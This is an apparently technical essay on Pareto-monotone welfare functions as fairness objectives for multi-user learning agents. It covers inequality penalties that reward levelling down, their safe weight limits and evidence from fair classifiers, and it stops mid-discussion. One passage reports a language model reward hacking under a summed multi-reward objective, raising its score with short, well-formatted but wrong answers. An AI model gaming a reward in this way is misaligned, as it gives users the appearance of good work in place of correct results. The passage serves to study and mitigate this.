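# Pareto-monotone welfare functions as fairness objectives for learning agents

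## How one objective can serve several people

A welfare function is a formula that combines each person's result into a single score. Economists devised such formulas to compare policies that help some people and hurt others, and machine learning researchers now use them as training objectives for software that acts for several people at once. A welfare function is Pareto-monotone, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if its score rises whenever one person's result improves and nobody else's gets worse. Some fairness objectives lack this property, and a system that maximises one of them may raise its score by making people worse off without benefiting anyone.

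### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program in training, the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training adjusts the policy so that total reward grows. The textbook version has one reward at each step. For agents with several users, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, replace that reward with a list that has an entry for each user. Every person then has a return, the total reward that person receives under a policy π:

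$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is person i's reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. A welfare function W combines all the returns into one number, $W(J_1, \ldots, J_n)$, for the agent to maximise. If only one person has a stake, it hardly matters whether W is the sum of the returns or the smallest of them, because the two are equal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this as the reason such normative questions don't arise in ordinary single-agent training.

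Agents with several users are already on the market. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then shares, including one that qualifies sales leads and one that prepares the month-end accounts. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a similar product built on the Grok chatbot.

The language models behind these agents mostly learned to serve one user at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on requests from several simulated users. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2 percent accuracy when the users' requests agreed and 86.8 percent when they clashed. Fixed rules, such as ranking users by seniority, determined whose request should take priority. The tests therefore measured how well a model follows a given order of priority, but did not address which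 order or formula would be fair.

Suppose a salesperson and an accountant share one such agent. Its time is limited, and it is better at sales leads than at bookkeeping, so an hour of its work does the salesperson about twice as much good. Three policies are possible, each written as a pair with the salesperson's return in front:

- P = (9, 1). The agent spends nearly all its time on leads.
- Q = (5, 3). It moves part of that time to the accounts.
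- R = (1, 1). It does as little for the accountant as under P, and neglects the leads as well.

### Why training needs a single number

R is easy to rule out because P is better for the salesperson and no worse for the accountant, and Q is better for both. P and Q are harder to order, since P is better for one person and Q for the other. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) makes the general point that lists of returns order policies only partially, so somebody has to add information about priorities to complete the ordering.

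A human adviser could just present P and Q, but an autonomous system has to carry out one of them, as Weng (2019) observes in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. Restricting the agent to Pareto-optimal policies, those that cannot be improved for one person without a loss to another, doesn't help much. There may be exponentially many of them, Weng notes, and being Pareto-optimal does not indicate that a policy is fair, since P is Pareto-optimal here.

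An agent can learn a set of policies and leave people to choose one at run time, an approach that *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews. This postpones the decision, but someone still has to make it. If the designer can state the welfare function in advance, the agent can learn the single policy that maximizes it.

Training also requires a single score for each attempt. GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model make several attempts at a task. It then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the spread of the scores, and makes the attempts with positive results more likely. If each attempt earns several rewards, they have to be combined into one score before this comparison. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points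 out that attempts with the same total then get the same treatment, however different their individual rewards.

Maximizing a sum can seriously reduce one of its terms. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with an equally weighted sum of three rewards, for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model shifted towards short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. These rewards measured qualities of an answer, but a sum of different people's returns can also rise while one person's return falls.

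The more general idea behind the practice is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the hypothesis excludes goals that nobody can compare or that have no common measure. With several users, the hypothesis is a substantive commitment because it requires comparing every pair of policies and measuring the salesperson's losses on the same scale as the accountant's gains.

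### The sum, the minimum and the three policies

The simplest welfare function is the sum of the returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this utilitarian sum as a common training reward. An obvious alternative is the minimum, the return of whoever is worst off.

| Policy | Salesperson | Accountant | Sum | Minimum | Gap |
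|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum ranks P first. Moving from P to Q takes 4 units from the salesperson and gives the accountant 2, so the total drops. An objective's exchange rate is the most units it allows a better-off person to lose so that a worse-off person gains one. Anyone who prefers Q accepts a rate of at least two to one. The sum's rate is always one to one, no matter who the people are or how badly one of them is doing.

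In practice, a more even result can require only a small loss in average performance. Weng trained two controllers for the traffic lights at a simulated intersection with eight lanes. One minimised the average wait over all lanes, and the other used a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-served lanes. The second controller's average wait was about 1.5 percent longer (427.05 time steps, compared with 420.72), but its waits were much more even across lanes.

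R is a levelled-down version of P. Levelling down means reducing inequality by making better-off people worse off while nobody gains. Here the salesperson loses 8 and the accountant gains nothing, so the gap closes. The sum correctly ranks R last, but the minimum gives both P and R a score of 1, so an agent choosing between only those two policies could settle on either. Such a function is weakly monotone, meaning that its score never falls when someone gains but may stay the same.

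### Conditions on a ranking

A welfare function ranks every possible list of returns. There are too many lists to check one by one, so people judge the function by general conditions. Five of these conditions matter most, and their definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025).

Under the strong Pareto principle, an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, so (9, 1) is better than (1, 1). A function is Pareto-monotone if its scores obey this principle. The sum obeys it, but the minimum does not, because it gives both of these outcomes a score of 1.

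Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which place in the list, so (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. A designer who counts the salesperson's return double, because sales bring in the revenue, gives up anonymity.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them. For example, moving 2 from the salesperson to the accountant improves (9, 1) to (7, 3). The sum fails this condition because both lists add up to 10. The step from P to Q is not a transfer of this sort, because the accountant receives only half of what the salesperson gives up, so someone can accept Pigou-Dalton and still prefer P to Q.

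Separability means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how people unaffected by the choice are faring. For example, suppose the third number in each outcome is the welfare of a lawyer to whom the choice makes no difference. If (5, 3, 2) is better than (9, 1, 2), then (5, 3, 100) is better than (9, 1, 100).

Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in everyone's level. Leximin, a refinement of the minimum, violates this. It ranks outcomes by their worst-off person and uses the next-worst-off only to break ties, so it ranks (2, 9) above (2, 5) but (1.999, 9) below (2, 5). Any reduction in the worst-off person's return in (2, 9), however small, reverses the ranking.

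Papers on reinforcement learning often use other names for these properties. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer require fair solutions to be efficient, impartial and equitable, which correspond closely to strong Pareto, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton. The sum is efficient and impartial but not equitable.

### Reasons for helping the worse off

Two people can agree that Q is better than P and disagree about why. The standard case for telling their reasons apart comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) puts the children's levels of well-being at (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb, with the healthy child's level listed first.

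Derek Parfit stipulated that each unit in these figures is a roughly equal benefit, whoever gets it, and the same condition applies to P, Q and R. A rise from 99 to 100 does a person as much good as a rise from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be money or hours of an agent's time, since the same resources usually do more for someone who has little. The figures already include that effect. Parfit explained in the longer lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995) that without this condition, nobody could ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

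A utilitarian holds that only the size of benefits matters, and chooses the suburb because its total is 34 rather than 30. Utilitarians often favour people who are badly off, because such people are often easier to help. Nagel removed that reason by stipulating that the healthy child would gain more.

An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The gap between the children is 16 in the suburb and 10 in the city, which is a reason to prefer the city. Taken alone, this principle gives no reason to prefer everyone being equally well off to everyone being equally badly off. Most egalitarians therefore also hold that it is better if people are better off, and they weigh the two considerations against each other. Here they would have to decide whether reducing the gap by 6 is worth reducing the total by 4.

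Prioritarianism also supports the city if the priority is strong enough, because it holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, whatever the gap between the children. One unit for a child at 9 may therefore outweigh five for a child at 20. Parfit compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Asking someone whether helping the ill child would be just as urgent if that child had no sibling shows which view they hold. Parfit suspected that Nagel would say yes, and was a prioritarian who didn't use the word.

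The priority has limits, since a large enough benefit to the healthy child would still take precedence. Formally, prioritarianism applies a concave transform, a rising curve that flattens, to each person's well-being and adds up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ranking that meets all five conditions above must take this form for a fixed group of people.

Engineers usually use "egalitarian welfare" to mean the minimum, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* does, but this differs from egalitarianism in Parfit's sense. An egalitarian in his sense thinks (9, 1) is bad in a way that (1, 1) is not, even though both have the same minimum.

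Egalitarians face what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that lowers the better off to everyone else's level and helps no one must be an improvement in one respect. This seems absurd to many people, though philosophers dispute how much the objection proves.

### What a designer has to decide

The shared agent's objective can transform each person's return before adding the results, weight people by their rank from worst off to best off, or subtract a penalty for inequality from the plain sum. The penalty is the most direct way to express a dislike of gaps, but it needs the most care because it favors R, which has the smallest gap in the table.

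Comparing people also requires a common scale of well-being. Software can count qualified leads and reconciled entries, but neither count measures well-being. If the salesperson's 9 would be 0.9 in the accountant's units, the wrong person looks badly off under P. The strength of the preference for fairness is a separate matter. Choosing Q over P requires an exchange rate of two to one, while choosing the city over the suburb requires five to one, and many people who accept the first rate will object to the second.

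Fairness is harder to define when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of the year and then delivers returns of either (9, 1) or (1, 9) to two users. Each user's expected return is 5, but one of them is certain to end up with 1. An ex ante objective applies the welfare function to the expected returns, (5, 5). An ex post objective applies it to each possible outcome and then averages the results. The two objectives can have different optimal policies.

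Training is approximate, so even with a well-chosen formula, an agent can learn badly and end up at something like R. The designer still has to test whether the trained agent helps one user when it can do so without making the other worse off.

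## Checking whether an inequality penalty can reward harm

A designer who dislikes the gap between 9 and 1 can take the average return and subtract something for inequality. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, list eight widely used measures of inequality. They include the range (the highest value minus the lowest), the standard deviation and the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. Any of them can fill the place of D in the same formula:

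$$W = \mu - \lambda D$$

Here μ is the mean return and λ is the weight on inequality. When λ is zero, W equals the mean, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. Tsang and Shehadeh say that λ controls the trade-off between efficiency and fairness, and their general formula requires only that it be positive. With some positive weights, however, W ranks R = (1, 1) above P = (9, 1).

### The test

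The test is to raise one person's return in a list of returns, keep everyone else's fixed, and compare the scores before and after. If the score falls for even one list and gain, the objective is not Pareto-monotone, and reversing that change gives a case in which harming someone raises the score and benefits nobody. If the score never falls but sometimes stays the same, the objective is only weakly monotone. Testing one person's gain at a time is enough, because any change that helps several people and harms no one can be broken down into single gains.

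An extra unit for one of n people raises the mean by 1/n, so the score rises only if the penalty, λD, grows by less than 1/n. A gain for the worst-off person usually shrinks the penalty, so the main case to check is a gain for the best-off person. Where outcomes are costs, such as travel times, the test reduces one person's cost instead, and the main case to check is a reduction for the person with the shortest journey.

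The test has to cover every list of returns the agent could bring about. Comparing only P and R can miss a fault, as it does with the variance penalty. The fault does no damage if the agent cannot lower a return without benefiting anyone, but most agents can do so by doing less work.

### Variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If person i's return $x_i$ rises slightly, the variance changes at the rate $2(x_i - \mu)/n$, so the score changes at the rate

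$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\bigl[1 - 2\lambda(x_i - \mu)\bigr]$$

This is negative whenever person i is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and under P the salesperson is 4 above the mean of 5. P has a variance of 16 and scores 5 − 8 = −3. R has no variance and scores 1, so the penalty ranks R above P. Q = (5, 3) scores highest, at 3.5, so a designer who checked only the top-ranked option would miss this problem.

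Now suppose the agent can give the salesperson any return from 1 to 9 while the accountant's stays at 1. The score climbs from 1 to 1.5 as the salesperson's return rises to 3, and then falls. An agent maximising this score would stop at (3, 1) and waste the other 6 units.

A smaller weight moves the threshold up without removing it. At λ = 0.2, P scores 1.8 and beats R, which looks reassuring. But (6, 1) scores 2.25, so the objective still favours taking 3 units from the salesperson for nothing. If returns have no upper limit, every positive λ fails somewhere. If they all lie within a band of width B, the furthest anyone can be above the mean is B(n − 1)/n, and the objective is Pareto-monotone over that band as long as

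$$\lambda \le \frac{n}{2(n-1)B}$$

For two people with returns between 1 and 9, the limit on the weight is 0.125. A weight of 0.125 still ranks Q above P, by 3.875 to 3. But the limit depends on the scale of the returns. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, or lets the agent run ten times as long before adding up the rewards, the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so a weight that was safe may no longer be safe.

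*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses this penalty to train a system in which a central controller hands out limited resources. The objective is (1 − β) times the total utility minus β times the variance, with β from 0 to 1. For two people, β = 0.5 gives the scores above, −3 for P and 1 for R. R scores higher than P whenever β is above one third.

Kumar and Yeoh prove that with perfect estimates and no weight on the future, a large enough β selects the fairest allocation. They offer this as evidence that β works as intended. If the options were P, Q and R, the fairest by their measure would be R. They also prove that, under the same conditions, the allocations chosen as β varies are Pareto-efficient with respect to total utility and the fairness score. R is efficient in this sense because neither P nor Q has as low a variance, but it is inefficient with respect to the individual utilities of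 the salesperson and the accountant.

### The same flaw in finance

This problem first arose in investing. A mean-variance investor values a portfolio by its average payoff minus a multiple of its variance. This is the same formula with possible market states in place of people, and it has the same defect, since a windfall in one good state can lower the portfolio's score. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) notes that mean-variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less". In its example, giving away 0.9 in one of three scenarios lets an investor achieve a better Sharpe ratio (average gain divided by standard deviation) than a rival market offers.

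*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) proposes a corrected score. It agrees with the mean-variance score wherever that score is monotone, and elsewhere it is the closest monotone approximation. The corrected score is the highest mean-variance score that can be reached by setting aside some amount and scoring the remainder. For P with λ = 0.5, this means setting aside 6 of the salesperson's 9 units, which leaves (3, 1) and a score of 1.5. R still scores 1, so P now ranks above R, and Q stays first with 3.5.

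The repair is incomplete, because *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that some gains leave the repaired score unchanged. For example, P and (3, 1) both score 1.5. An investor may not care much about such a tie, but for the salesperson it means that an agent could settle on either 9 or 3.

### The gap between best and worst

The range is easier to analyse. Suppose the best-off of n people gains one unit. The mean rises by 1/n and the range by 1, so the score changes by 1/n − λ. Anyone in the middle can gain without widening the range, and a gain for the worst-off person narrows it or leaves it unchanged. The objective is therefore Pareto-monotone for 0 ≤ λ < 1/n.

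For two people the limit is 1/2:

| Policy | Mean | Gap | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (9, 1) | 5 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Q = (5, 3) | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| R = (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Below the limit, the penalty is a familiar welfare function in disguise. Call the higher return a and the lower one b, and collect the terms:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \lambda(a-b) = \left(\tfrac12 + \lambda\right) b + \left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right) a$$

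The right-hand side is generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum of returns sorted from worst to best, with positive, decreasing weights. At λ = 0.4 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. At λ = 1/2 the better-off person's weight is zero and the score equals the lower return, so P and R tie. Above 1/2 that weight is negative, so the salesperson's gains lower the score.

The ratio of the weights, (1/2 + λ)/(1/2 − λ), is the exchange rate. Choosing Q over P requires a rate above two to one, which means λ must exceed 1/6. For moving to the city in Nagel's example, the rate must be above five to one, so λ must exceed 1/3. Both thresholds are below the limit, so with two people a strong concern for the worse off doesn't require an unsafe weight.

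The safe range of λ shrinks as more people use the shared agent. Suppose a lawyer joins two existing users and has a return of 1. At λ = 0.4, which was safe for two users, (9, 1, 1) scores 0.47 and (1, 1, 1) scores 1, so cutting the first user's return from 9 to 1 raises the score even though nobody gains. The limit on λ fell from 1/2 to 1/3 when the lawyer joined, without any change by the designer.

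With four or more people, the range is also unaffected by transfers among those in the middle. Moving 2 units from the second person to the third turns (9, 6, 2, 1) into (9, 4, 4, 1) and leaves both the mean and the range unchanged, even though the Pigou-Dalton principle counts the transfer as an improvement. So although a small range penalty is Pareto-monotone for any number of people, it matches generalized Gini welfare exactly only for two or three.

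### Adding up all the gaps

Summing the gaps between all pairs also takes account of the people in the middle. In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) gives an example in which this sum is subtracted from the total. The list (3, 2, 1) has a total of 6 and gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so it scores 2. Raising the first person to 4 lowers the score to 1, and cutting that person to 2 raises it to 3, so the measure fails the monotonicity test. Enflo's purpose was to show that the worst-off person counts for more even under this measure, and that is true, since raising the last person from 1 to 2 lifts the score to 5.

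The penalty rewards harm when the weight on each gap is too large. When the best-off of n people gains one unit, the total rises by 1 and n − 1 gaps widen by 1 each, so the weight must stay below 1/(n − 1). For three people the limit is 1/2, and Enflo's example uses a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.4, the lists (2, 2, 1), (3, 2, 1) and (4, 2, 1) score 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, so the score rises as the best-off person gains.

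Penalties on gaps between groups need the same care. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that adds up absolute differences in reward between agents who differ in a sensitive attribute. One part covers rewards already received, another covers predicted rewards, and a weight λ scales the whole penalty. If a designer subtracts such a sum from the agents' total return, a gain for someone in the better-off group who is ahead of everyone in the other group widens the gap with each of them. With 20 agents in that other group, the weight on each gap has to stay below 1/20 for the gain to raise the objective.

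Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can maximise efficiency subject to a cap on inequality, a version Tsang and Shehadeh also describe. A cap of 2 on the gap works well with the three policies, since it excludes P and leaves Q as the better of the remaining two. A cap of 1 also excludes Q, so the agent has to choose R. Whatever the cap, this rule fails the test at the limit, where a further gain for the better-off person alone turns a permitted outcome into a forbidden one.

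### A rule for penalties that scale with the stakes

Many measures of inequality, including the range, the standard deviation and the sum of gaps, double when all returns double. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) derives a general condition for such measures in terms of financial losses. In terms of returns, the score never falls when someone gains if and only if the penalty λD never exceeds the mean return minus the minimum return.

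The condition is necessary because a penalty larger than the distance between the mean and the lowest return puts the score below that return. Giving everyone the lowest return would remove the inequality and score exactly that return, so levelling down would raise the score. A score below the lowest return is therefore a quick warning sign for any objective of the form W = μ − λD, including the variance version, as long as D is zero under equality. P scored −3 under the variance penalty and 0.2 under the gap penalty with λ = 0.6, both below the accountant's return of 1.

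The condition is also sufficient if the inequality D of two lists added together is never more than the sum of their separate inequalities. When nobody loses from a change, everybody's gains form a list with no negative entries. Adding this list to the original one raises the score by at least the score of the gains alone. Under the condition, that score is no less than the smallest gain, which is zero or more.

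To find the largest safe weight, look for the list whose mean is closest to its minimum relative to D. For the standard deviation this is a list in which one person is ahead by some amount t and everyone else ties at the bottom. The mean is t/n above the minimum, and the standard deviation is $t\sqrt{n-1}/n$. Dividing the first by the second gives the limit:

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The limit is 1 for two people, 1/2 for five and 1/10 for 101. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing a standard deviation, which makes the result slightly larger and lowers the limit to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

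The average absolute distance from the mean puts a looser limit on λ. For the same list, the limit is n/(2(n − 1)), which is always above 1/2, so a designer can keep λ at 1/2 as the group grows. The drawback is that transfers between two people on the same side of the mean don't change the score unless one of them crosses it.

Han and colleagues also allow a curve in place of a fixed weight. For example, a designer could ignore gaps of up to 2 units and penalise only the excess. The objective stays monotone as long as the curve's slope never exceeds the largest safe fixed weight.

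### Multiplying by one minus the Gini index

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 under perfect equality and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index doesn't look like subtraction, but it is. The index equals the sum of the gaps between all pairs divided by n²μ, so the mean cancels:

$$\mu(1-G) = \mu - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

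If the best-off person gains one unit, the mean rises by 1/n and the penalty by (n − 1)/n², so the score rises by 1/n². The same gain for anyone else raises the score by more. This objective is therefore Pareto-monotone for any number of people, and it is another form of generalized Gini welfare. For two people, the weights are 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the better-off person, so P scores 3, Q scores 3.5 and R scores 1.

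The penalty can be made somewhat stronger, since the limit on λ in μ(1 − λG) is n/(n − 1), which is slightly more than 1 in a large group. A common adjustment to the index has the same effect as setting λ to this limit. The ordinary index can't reach 1 in small groups (for two people with non-negative returns its maximum is 1/2), so analysts sometimes multiply it by n/(n − 1). Enflo multiplies the total by one minus this rescaled index and finds that (1, 1) and (2, 1) both score 2. Gains to the best-off person don't change this score, which is also why P and R tie. Enflo notes that the strong Pareto principle is satisfied when the ordinary index is used.

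### Fehr and Schmidt's limit

Economists who study behaviour put a similar restriction on individual preferences. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in experiments often turn down unequal offers, even at a cost to themselves. In their model for two players, player i receives the money $x_i$ and has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

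The weight α measures how much player i minds being behind, and β measures how much player i minds being ahead. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, no larger than α, and below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this very implausible.

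They saw no reason for an upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has an α of 4 will give up a dollar to cost the other player 1.25 dollars, and they thought bargaining experiments suggested that some people are like this. So β < 1 guarantees only that a player welcomes their own gains. Whatever the value of β, an agent that maximised the accountant's utility in this model would reduce the salesperson's money.

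If the agent maximises the sum of both utilities, the person behind loses α times the gap and the person ahead loses β times the gap, so the sum is the total payoff minus (α + β) times the gap. It passes the test only if α + β is below 1. The limit is the same in larger groups whose members share the same weights, because Fehr and Schmidt divide each person's comparisons by n − 1. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the model from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. A sum that uses these means passes, because they add up to 0.798, but one that uses the α of 4 fails because that weight alone is far above the limit.

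The payoffs in this model are money, not well-being. If the accountant is unhappy about being behind, raising the salesperson's pay makes the accountant worse off, so it doesn't hold everyone else fixed as the test requires. That unhappiness belongs in the accountant's return, and including it in a penalty as well would count it twice.

### Why subtraction is not the fault

Subtracting inequality from the total does not always reward harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a result called the decomposition theorem, which shows that for any anonymous and continuous ranking that obeys both the strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton principles, there is some inequality measure I such that the total minus I gives exactly the same ranking.

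The measure can be defined using e, the level of well-being that would make the outcome just as good as the actual one if everyone had it. The measure, I, is the total minus n times e, which is the amount of well-being the group could give up in exchange for perfect equality without making the outcome worse. Subtracting I from the total leaves n times e, and a higher e always means a better outcome. Pigou-Dalton ensures that I is positive whenever returns are unequal.

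A prioritarian who adds up square roots gives P a score of √9 + √1 = 4. Two people at 4 each would score the same, so e is 4. P's total is 10 and n times e is 8, so the penalty is 2. R has a total of 2 and no penalty, so moving from R to P adds 8 to the total and only 2 to the penalty. Under such a ranking, any gain may increase the penalty, but always by less than the gain itself.

No fixed multiple of the gap could replace this penalty, because the penalty depends on how well off people are. The gap between 108 and 100 is also 8, but the square roots imply a penalty of only about 0.08. A variance or range penalty would be as large here as it was for P.

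The theorem also implies that the formula for an objective does not establish why someone chose it. In *Equality versus Priority*, Fleurbaey (2015) argues that some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank outcomes identically for different reasons. Someone who writes the objective as a total minus a penalty need not believe that inequality is bad in itself, and someone who sums square roots may believe that it is. Egalitarians do differ, however, in how large a weight they can accept. Those whom Derek Parfit called moderate always rank a levelled-down outcome lower overall, so their weights must stay within the safe ranges. Strong egalitarians accept levelling down in some cases, so they may choose a weight beyond the limit deliberately.

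In the table below, n is the number of people and B is the width of the band that contains all returns. Zero weight is always safe. A weight exactly at a limit marked "below" makes the objective weakly monotone. If the objective starts from the total instead of the mean, the limits on λ in the first five rows are n times as large.

| Objective | Safe range | Two people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
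| Mean − λ × variance, returns unlimited | No positive λ | None | None |
| Mean − λ × variance, returns within B | λ up to n/(2(n − 1)B) | 0.125 if B = 8 | 0.069 if B = 8 |
| Mean − λ × (highest − lowest) | λ below 1/n | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean − λ × standard deviation | λ below 1/√(n − 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mean − λ × average distance from the mean | λ below n/(2(n − 1)) | 1 | 0.56 |
| Total − λ × sum of gaps between pairs | λ below 1/(n − 1) | 1 | 0.11 |
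| Mean × (1 − λ × Gini index) | λ below n/(n − 1) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Sum of Fehr-Schmidt utilities, same weights for all | α + β below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired mean-variance score, returns unlimited | Weakly monotone at best | None | None |
| Highest total under a cap on the gap | No cap that ever binds | None | None |

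## What happened when trained systems were penalised for inequality

An inequality penalty that can reward harm in theory may cause none in practice, because training might never reach the outcomes where the flaw matters. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, programs that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse. Researchers usually compare groups by a rate, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. This rate corresponds to a person's return in the case of a learning agent.

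### How a gap can close from above

Demographic parity requires a classifier to have the same acceptance rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires it to have the same recall, which is the share of true cases it finds. Neither specifies what the shared rate should be, so a cancer test that finds 60 percent of cancers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity as fully as one that finds 90 percent.

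In practice, the level at which groups are equalised depends on accuracy, because developers look for the most accurate classifier that comes close enough to parity. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* with a hypothetical system that misses more lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Moving some borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk" finds more cancers. The gap also narrows if some borderline white patients are moved from "high risk" to "low risk", but the system then misses cancers it used to find. Reclassifying borderline cases reduces accuracy only slightly in either group, so a method that maximises accuracy under parity tends to do both.

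Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on census data about income and enforced three kinds of parity in turn. Each time, the worse-performing group's rate rose and the other group's rate fell. IBM's AI Fairness 360 produced the same pattern on German credit data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for any loss to the better-off group that the worse-off group's gain did not require. This is broader than the usual meaning, in which nobody gains. They acknowledge that the toolkit runs don't establish that the losses were unnecessary. Levelling down is hard to check for when developers report only the gap between groups, because the gap can close through gains to the worse-off group or losses to the better-off group.

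*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow et al., 2022) found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed the recall gap between groups by lowering average recall for every group, across a range of tasks. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who describe these results, suspect poor training. None of the methods analysed measured error rates on examples held out from training. Large image models make almost no mistakes on their training examples, so errors on those examples reveal little about which groups the model serves badly. The models had probably just become worse in general, and the smaller gap made this look like progress.

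### When the best possible classifier lowers both rates

Better training would not always prevent this. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies the most accurate rule possible under a parity requirement, given complete knowledge of the population, so training errors cannot explain its results. The results are proofs about such ideal rules and use no data from deployed systems.

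If the rule may use group membership, the best rule under parity sets a stricter threshold for the group with the higher rate and a more lenient one for the other. This never raises the higher rate or lowers the lower one, so parity cannot make both groups worse off. If the image models could use group membership, a fall in everyone's recall was therefore not the best response to the requirement.

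The result changes if the rule cannot use group membership. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. Suppose a lender sees only whether applicants live in the north or the south of a city:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the north | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants in the south | 40 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate if the lender accepts only the north | 60% | 20% |
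| Rate after it also refuses 40 northerners | 30% | 10% |
| Rate after it instead adds 60 southerners | 80% | 60% |

The last two rows assume that the lender's changes affect the two groups in proportion to their numbers in each area. Both changes cut the gap from 40 points to 20, but the first lowers both groups' rates and the second raises both. The 20 members of group B in the north are what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates. They resemble the advantaged group on paper, so they lose their loans when the lender becomes stricter with applicants who fit that profile.

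The lender's choice depends on how much each change reduces accuracy per point of gap closed. If refusing an accepted northerner always reduces it less than accepting a southerner, the most accurate rule only refuses people, and both rates fall. If accepting southerners always reduces it less, both rates rise. Yang and colleagues prove this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates.

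A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily make a group better off. When the rule can use group membership, a smaller share of the people it accepts from the disadvantaged group are qualified. Someone who defaults on a loan may end up worse off than someone the lender refused.

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen had earlier traced similar losses in support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on each side. They limited how strongly a person's position relative to the boundary could vary with group membership. A smaller tolerance, ε, made the limit stricter. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who received the favourable classification.

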